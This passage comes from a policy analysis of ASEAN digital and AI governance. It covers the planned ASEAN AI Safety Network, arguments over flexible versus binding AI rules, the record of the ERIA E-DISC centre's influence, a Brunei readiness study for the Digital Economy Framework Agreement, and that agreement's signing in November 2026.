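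The roundtable report recommends strengthening the ASEAN AI Safety Network, which did not yet exist at the time. Malaysia proposed the network, also called ASEAN AI SAFE, and made it a Priority Economic Deliverable for its year as ASEAN chair. It is meant to help governments share knowledge, coordinate research and develop safeguards, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, a summary by a civil society project. These are the tasks of a forum and research body rather than a regulator.

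Setting up the ASEAN AI Safety Network has taken longer than planned. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the project in January 2025, and a Malaysian government centre then led a feasibility study and consultations (MyDIGITAL, *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety*). In August, Kao (2025) expected the network to begin formally by early 2026 (*Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*). On 26 October 2025, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration establishing it (ASEAN, 2025), but they left its operating rules and funding to ministers.

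The ministers endorsed the declaration in January 2026 and chose Kuala Lumpur for the secretariat, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026). The plan in the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected Launch 2026* also includes a governing council of senior officials. In May, Kao said the network would be established "late this year", but it does not seem to have opened by early December 2026. E-DISC's main recommendation on safety therefore depends on a network that still has no public record of work.

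### Should ASEAN's AI rules be flexible or binding?

Prilliadi and most of the roundtable's participants favour flexible rules, mainly because of cost. A large company can hire lawyers for each market, but a start-up with ten employees may give up on a country that requires it to store data locally. Participants also thought governments should adapt existing laws and watch for new risks before writing laws specifically for AI. Technology changes quickly, so a detailed law might soon regulate the wrong thing.

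The case for binding rules starts with Prilliadi's own finding that bias, data and security were inadequately covered even though ASEAN already had a voluntary guide. More voluntary principles may not change that. Careful companies will follow them, but others can save money by ignoring them. A guideline that no court can enforce also does little for someone whom a faulty system misdiagnoses or refuses a loan.

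Supporters of flexibility can answer that a binding rule is no better if a country lacks the staff to enforce it. Governments might also agree only on a text too weak to protect anyone. Such bargaining can also be slow. CNA's *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact* (2026) reported on 14 November that DEFA had taken several years and reflected members' differing readiness.

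But DEFA also supports the other side, because eleven governments at very different stages of development signed a binding agreement. Poorer members could have more time to comply, and strict duties could apply only to uses that can seriously hurt people, such as those in medicine. The founders of FathomX, which makes software to detect breast cancer, told the roundtable that they had put commercial deployment first instead of waiting for clear regulation. The company tested its product with clinical partners and later won approvals, but a less careful company could skip the tests.

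Participants at the roundtable were inconsistent about whether rules should be binding. They recommended non-binding guidelines but also called for "binding instruments like DEFA" and a regional data framework loosely modelled on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which is binding law. The best way to reconcile these views is to ask whom each rule would bind. Start-ups want firm promises from governments not to block data, and looser duties for themselves. That is reasonable for a company, but it leaves out the people who use AI products or whose data trains those products, and they may need firm promises from companies.

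Flexible rules seem adequate for an app that writes advertisements or plans deliveries, but they are much harder to defend for medical tools or for models that could do harm in several countries at once. Singapore's government already wants firmer international arrangements for serious risks. At the United Nations in September 2026, its foreign minister called for common rules and testing standards, and perhaps a new institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026).

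### Which risks do these papers cover?

E-DISC's staff and guests write mostly about risks that businesses and officials already face. Participants at the roundtable described image and text tools that misrepresent Southeast Asian people and places because their developers trained them on data from elsewhere. The main worry about data is that national rules divide it between countries, although some participants also wanted stronger privacy protection and clearer consent. Both papers discuss energy in detail.

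ERIA presents AI as a source of new jobs, but participants worried that successful AI start-ups need very few employees while ASEAN is training large numbers of young people for the field. One founder's small team had built a product with 1.5 million users. Participants expected most graduates to work for large companies and government agencies instead, and recommended retraining for everyone else. They did not estimate how many jobs AI would create or remove, so the optimism about new jobs has little support.

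The 2025 extension of the ASEAN AI Guide also deals with frontier and systemic risks. Frontier risks come from the most capable models, which might help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, or might act in ways their operators cannot control. Systemic risks spread through a whole economy or society, for instance when many banks rely on the same faulty model. Neither the brief nor the roundtable report examines these risks in depth. The keynote presented AI agents, which operate computers with little supervision, mainly as a way to automate office work. The roundtable's recommendations treat safety as a way to promote trust and make national rules compatible.

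This omission is partly explained by the audience, since a founder looking for customers has little influence over how a foreign laboratory trains its models. But the advice to adapt foreign models makes it more serious. If hundreds of ASEAN companies build on the same few models, a hidden fault in one of them could reach hospitals, banks and ministries in several countries at once. The AI Safety Network could test widely used foreign models and share the results. This would be more practical than building every model locally, which would be expensive and might produce less reliable models. Kao has said that the network will support tests of models' compliance with rules through sandbox cooperation with China, but testing for dangerous abilities would require different experts and much closer access to the models.

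## How have ASEAN bodies used E-DISC's work?

ASEAN bodies have invited E-DISC staff to speak, named the centre in official statements and endorsed one of its events. The centre's manager is also studying whether Brunei is ready for DEFA. But there is no public evidence that ASEAN has adopted a policy because E-DISC recommended it.

Some of these uses are much better evidence of influence than others. From weakest to strongest, they are:

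1. An invitation to speak, which shows only that the organisers wanted to hear from the centre.
2. A mention in an official statement. Governments have to agree on the wording, but polite wording costs them nothing.
3. Endorsement by a committee, where officials put their name to a particular activity.
4. A commissioned study, where a public body wants an answer and gives time or information to get it.
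5. Adoption of a recommendation, where governments do what the centre advised, at least partly because it advised it.

Adoption is the hardest to establish, because several advisers often recommend the same thing.

### Invitations to speak

Daisuke Nakayama, E-DISC's chief manager, spoke at the ASEAN Secretariat's 11th ASEAN Economic Community Dialogue in 2024, a meeting on how to govern AI. More than 650 people attended in person or online, according to ERIA's *11th ASEAN Economic Community Dialogue discusses governance to unlock AI opportunity*. Nakayama said that some member states lag behind in AI because they have less technology and invest less in research. He does not appear to have proposed a particular rule. ERIA and Microsoft, which sells AI, were the secretariat's "knowledge partners" for the event, so both may have had some say in the programme.

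At a ministerial roundtable during the ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit in August 2025, Rillo, whose ERIA department contains E-DISC, called for common AI standards and trusted cross-border data flows, with separate rules for each sector. Malaysia's digital minister chaired the roundtable, and representatives of six other ASEAN countries attended. ERIA (2025) published its account of the meeting on E-DISC's page, although Rillo spoke under his ERIA title. The meeting adopted a chairman's statement, but ERIA does not report whether it included either proposal.

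Two events in 2026 were ERIA's rather than the centre's. On 12 May, ERIA and the Tech for Good Institute, a think tank, held a closed roundtable in Jakarta on governing new technologies. The Jakarta Post's *ASEAN told to strengthen approaches, frameworks for digital transformation* (2026) names Rillo and Randeep Kaur, ERIA's digital and AI policy economist, among the speakers. Kaur discussed how the scale and complexity of AI systems strain existing data protection rules.

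Kaur also spoke in August at the ASEAN Law Forum in Hanoi, which ERIA co-organised with the European Union and two UN agencies for Vietnam's justice ministry and the ASEAN Secretariat. She argued that countries should not try to control every layer of AI technology themselves, and that smaller language models can help with cost, confidentiality and local languages. ERIA (2026) does not list any of ERIA's speakers there with an E-DISC title. The only link between either event and the centre is that Rillo was at the Jakarta event, and he has many other responsibilities at ERIA.

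### Mentions in official statements

ERIA published a list of official mentions for 2023, which includes a note by tourism ministers on one of ERIA's studies. Leaders welcomed E-DISC in 2022, before it had done any work, so later statements are more informative about how its work has been used.

The ASEAN–Japan Future Design and Action Plan is a programme for economic cooperation until 2033. In the version that METI (2023) published, the centre was to help launch a study group of companies and officials on supply chains. The group would then draw up a roadmap for improving supply chains. The plan lists METI and ERIA as responsible for this task, but no ASEAN body.

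A year later, the revised plan from METI (2024) repeated the task word for word, apart from the centre's newer name. It still called for the group's launch, so either the work was slow or nobody had updated the text. The second explanation is plausible because ERIA published supply-chain reports on the same subject in February 2024.

In a September 2024 statement, the economic ministers of the East Asia Summit acknowledged the centre's research and technical support, which they said "could contribute to digital transformation in the region" (ASEAN, 2024). The statement gets the centre's name slightly wrong and does not mention any particular paper or result.

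The most favourable mention came on 24 September 2025, when ASEAN's economic ministers met their Japanese counterpart in Kuala Lumpur. In a joint statement, the ministers noted E-DISC's contributions, welcomed its work on all three of its priorities and encouraged it to continue (METI, 2025). But METI's minister co-chaired the meeting, and METI had announced the centre's funding, so the praise came partly from a donor.

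The East Asia Summit's economic ministers met in the same city the next day. In *The Thirteenth EAS Economic Ministers' Meeting Joint Media Statement* (2025), they commended ERIA's research and noted its report on environmental and social standards, but did not mention E-DISC. A single omission from a two-page statement is weak evidence, but it suggests that the centre matters more to ASEAN's relations with Japan than to the wider group of governments that welcomed it in 2022.

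### COSTI's endorsement

When Hachiyama presented the new centre at the 84th meeting of COSTI, ASEAN's science and technology committee, members "appreciated" the presentation and said they expected future support from ERIA, according to eTrade for all. COSTI later endorsed the second start-up roundtable in April 2025. All ten countries that were then ASEAN members sent representatives. ASEAN reports the endorsement on its science and technology website, making it one of the few parts of E-DISC's record that can be confirmed from a source other than ERIA.

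However, COSTI endorsed only the roundtable itself, not the proposals its participants went on to make for shared computing centres, public purchases from AI start-ups and a regional data framework. Those proposals would cost money or require new rules, and endorsing the event did not commit anyone to either. COSTI does not appear to have published a response to the roundtable's report.

The endorsement probably still helped. Officials are more likely to attend a meeting that their own committee supports, and E-DISC needs them there for its proposals to make progress.

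### The study of Brunei's readiness for DEFA

E-DISC's closest work with a government is a 2026 study of whether Brunei can carry out its commitments under DEFA. Mahusin leads the study, and the partners are Brunei's Ministry of Transport and Infocommunications, its authority for the information technology industry, and Universiti Brunei Darussalam. ERIA lists the study under its own name and does not say who requested or paid for it, so it may not have been commissioned.

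ERIA labels the study a Priority Economic Deliverable of the Philippines' year as ASEAN chair, which is odd for research on one country. ERIA probably uses the label because it counts the study as support for the signing of DEFA, which BusinessWorld reported was itself a deliverable.

Brunei is a sensible choice. An earlier ERIA brief, *Understanding the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, used an ASEAN index to identify the six countries most ready for digital integration. Singapore came first, and Brunei was not among the six.

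Mahusin's study has four parts, which ERIA calls pillars. Two are foundations that a country needs before it can carry out the agreement at all:

- Digital infrastructure: whether the basic systems for digital trade are available and reliable.
- Institutions: whether the necessary laws and regulations exist and are adequate, and whether regulators have the powers they need.

The other two affect how well the agreement will work in practice:

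- Skills: whether training and education produce enough people who can work in a digital economy.
- Support for business: how far companies use digital tools, and what government help, investment and opportunities new firms can find.

The researchers start with existing documents and the Digital Economy Framework Agreement Survey (DEFARIS), which produces numerical results. They then hold a workshop with people affected by the agreement to find out the reasons for those results. For example, if regulators scored low in the survey, participants could explain whether the cause was a missing law, too few staff or companies that had never heard of the rules.

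The survey produces a score called the DEFA Readiness Index (DEFARI). It measures how mature Brunei's institutions are, meaning whether the relevant systems and practices exist and work properly. The scores are based on the judgement of experts who answer structured questions. ERIA states that the index is not "a formal legal compliance audit".

The index is broader and less exact than a legal audit, which would check whether Brunei's law satisfies each article of the agreement. If Brunei had a sound law on electronic signatures but its banks refused to accept them, the law might pass an audit, but experts would probably give the system a lower score. Brunei could also score well overall and still have one regulation that violates the agreement. An audit would have been premature anyway, because governments had not yet signed the agreement when ERIA described the study.

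Expert judgement is a suitable way to assess whether institutions work, since this can't be determined from the text of a law. But the results will depend heavily on who the experts are. In a country as small as Brunei, many of the people who know the system best also run it, and the ministry in charge is a partner in the study. ERIA has not explained how many people it is surveying, how it chooses them or how it weights each pillar.

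ERIA does not appear to have published results by early December 2026. It plans to turn the findings into recommendations that fit Brunei's digital plans and its effort to diversify its economy. A single score for one country will be hard to interpret, so the study would be more useful if ERIA repeated it in Brunei later or asked the same questions in Cambodia or Laos.

### AI in Health and the ASEAN Digital Outlook

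The AI in Health programme is also a deliverable of the Philippine chair, but it is ERIA's project. Rillo and Chen lead it with the Philippine Department of Science and Technology. They are to assess how ASEAN countries already use AI in health research, identify gaps, and then draft a regional action plan. The aims include stronger data governance and common standards for developing health products that use AI. ERIA does not name E-DISC as a partner.

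ERIA has another large assignment in the centre's field, the ASEAN Digital Outlook, a regular report on the region's digital progress. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the Secretary-General's proposal for the report in January 2025. Chen is leading that work too, with Malaysia's digital ministry. A first report on skills and new technologies is due in 2027 and a full edition in 2028. ASEAN bodies rely on ERIA for digital research, but the centre doesn't always do that research.

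### The ASEAN–Japan AI roadmap

The ASEAN–Japan AI Innovation and Co-Creation Roadmap comes closest to being an adopted document. It is meant to help ASEAN countries use AI, with Japanese support for training, business cases and knowledge sharing. ASEAN's economic ministers and METI welcomed it in September 2025 and thanked ERIA for its contribution.

The ministers thanked ERIA for its work on the roadmap but did not specify which parts it had written. They praised E-DISC in the next paragraph without connecting it to the roadmap, though its staff may have contributed.

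Japan, not ERIA, proposed the roadmap. METI's *日ASEAN経済大臣会合* (2024), a Japanese summary of the previous year's meeting, describes it as a new Japanese proposal that the ministers noted with approval. ERIA helped to develop a plan that its main digital donor had already put to ASEAN. That takes expertise and trust, but it is different from persuading governments to do something new.

On 26 October 2025, Japan proposed a similarly named programme, the ASEAN-Japan Co-Creation Initiative for Artificial Intelligence (AI). Japan's foreign ministry presents it as a separate effort. It includes help with national AI strategies and laws.

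### DEFA's signing and what remains

ASEAN's governments signed DEFA in Manila on 14 November 2026, after talks that began in September 2023. The negotiators had struggled with the last issues. Ministers told them on 7 May to settle all of them, and the negotiators finished at a meeting on 27–29 May, according to ASEAN (2026).

The agreement sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI. It also covers digital identity, competition and the movement of skilled workers. It will replace ASEAN's 2019 agreement on electronic commerce. Cepeda (2026) reports in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* that it is to take effect 180 days after the signing, which would be in mid-May 2027.

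Several steps remain before then. Marie Sherylyn Aquia, a director at the Philippine trade department, said before the talks ended that countries would need to approve the text domestically and that the Philippines would have to ratify it. It is unclear what happens if a country has not finished when the 180 days are up. Officials are still planning how to carry out the agreement. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, hopes to have a few projects ready, such as linked payment systems, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents.

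Gan said that countries ready for a particular project could start it and let the rest join later. This should keep one reluctant government from holding up ten others, but it could also leave the poorest members out of the most useful projects for years. Brunei's study is relevant because a government needs to know what it lacks before it can choose which projects to join.

Officials hope the agreement will lift the digital economy to as much as US$2 trillion by 2030, about double the level on current trends, according to *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026). That baseline already looks too high. Cepeda cites a report by Google, Temasek and Bain that puts the digital economy at US$368 billion in 2026 and expects it to pass US$1 trillion by 2035, five years later than ASEAN's own projection. The studies may define the digital economy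 differently, but a gap that large makes the US$2 trillion figure difficult to rely on.

### Does DEFA follow E-DISC's advice?

Public accounts of DEFA match some of the five recommendations that E-DISC's Prilliadi made in May 2025:

| Prilliadi's recommendation | What officials have said about DEFA |
|---|---|
| Flexible provisions on AI and other new technologies | ASEAN lists AI among the areas covered. Gan describes flexibility over when countries join projects, which is a different matter from flexible AI rules. |
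| Training for officials and workers | ASEAN lists the mobility of digital workers. Gan called for investment in training, but as a job for governments. |
| Help for small businesses to adopt AI | ASEAN expects small businesses to benefit, but mentions no grants, tax benefits or regulatory sandboxes. |
| Datasets for local languages and cultures | Not in ASEAN's summary. |
| Incentives for green data centres and smart grids | Not in ASEAN's summary. |

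The clearest match is the inclusion of AI, but negotiators were almost certainly discussing it before Prilliadi wrote his brief. The talks had been running for twenty months by then. ASEAN (2025) had also drawn up a Responsible AI Roadmap in line with the provisions of the coming agreement, which Prilliadi's brief cites, so he was supporting an idea that ASEAN officials already had.

When governments announced in late 2025 that they had agreed on most of DEFA, it also contained commitments on cross-border data flows and source code protection, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement substantially concludes, key agreements and MOU signed*. Prilliadi had discussed both as familiar subjects of trade agreements, so the negotiators probably did not need his brief to think of them.

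Rillo's proposal for separate data rules in each sector is closer to what Gan described. Gan said that countries could agree to let data move in particular sectors, with safeguards for privacy, business secrets and national security. But that is an obvious compromise when some governments will not open every sector at once, and nobody has publicly traced Gan's idea to Rillo.

ERIA also reached negotiators through workshops. In May 2025 it ran one with Australian support to prepare Lao officials for the talks (ERIA, 2025). In December it organised another with the Lao trade ministry, on AI and digital trade. Training a country's negotiators may well affect what they ask for, perhaps more than a four-page brief does. However, there is no sign that E-DISC ran either workshop.

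The World Economic Forum's *ASEAN Digital Economy Agreement Leadership (ASEAN DEAL) Project* also offers research and business meetings on DEFA, in collaboration with the ASEAN Secretariat and member states and with money from a Korean-backed fund. When ASEAN announced the end of the talks, it referred to "studies" of the agreement's economic benefits but credited neither ERIA nor E-DISC. The policy briefs that E-DISC prepared for the negotiations may have changed a clause or strengthened a government's case. Establishing that would require comparing drafts of the agreement from before and after negotiators received the briefs, or a negotiator's account of what the briefs changed.
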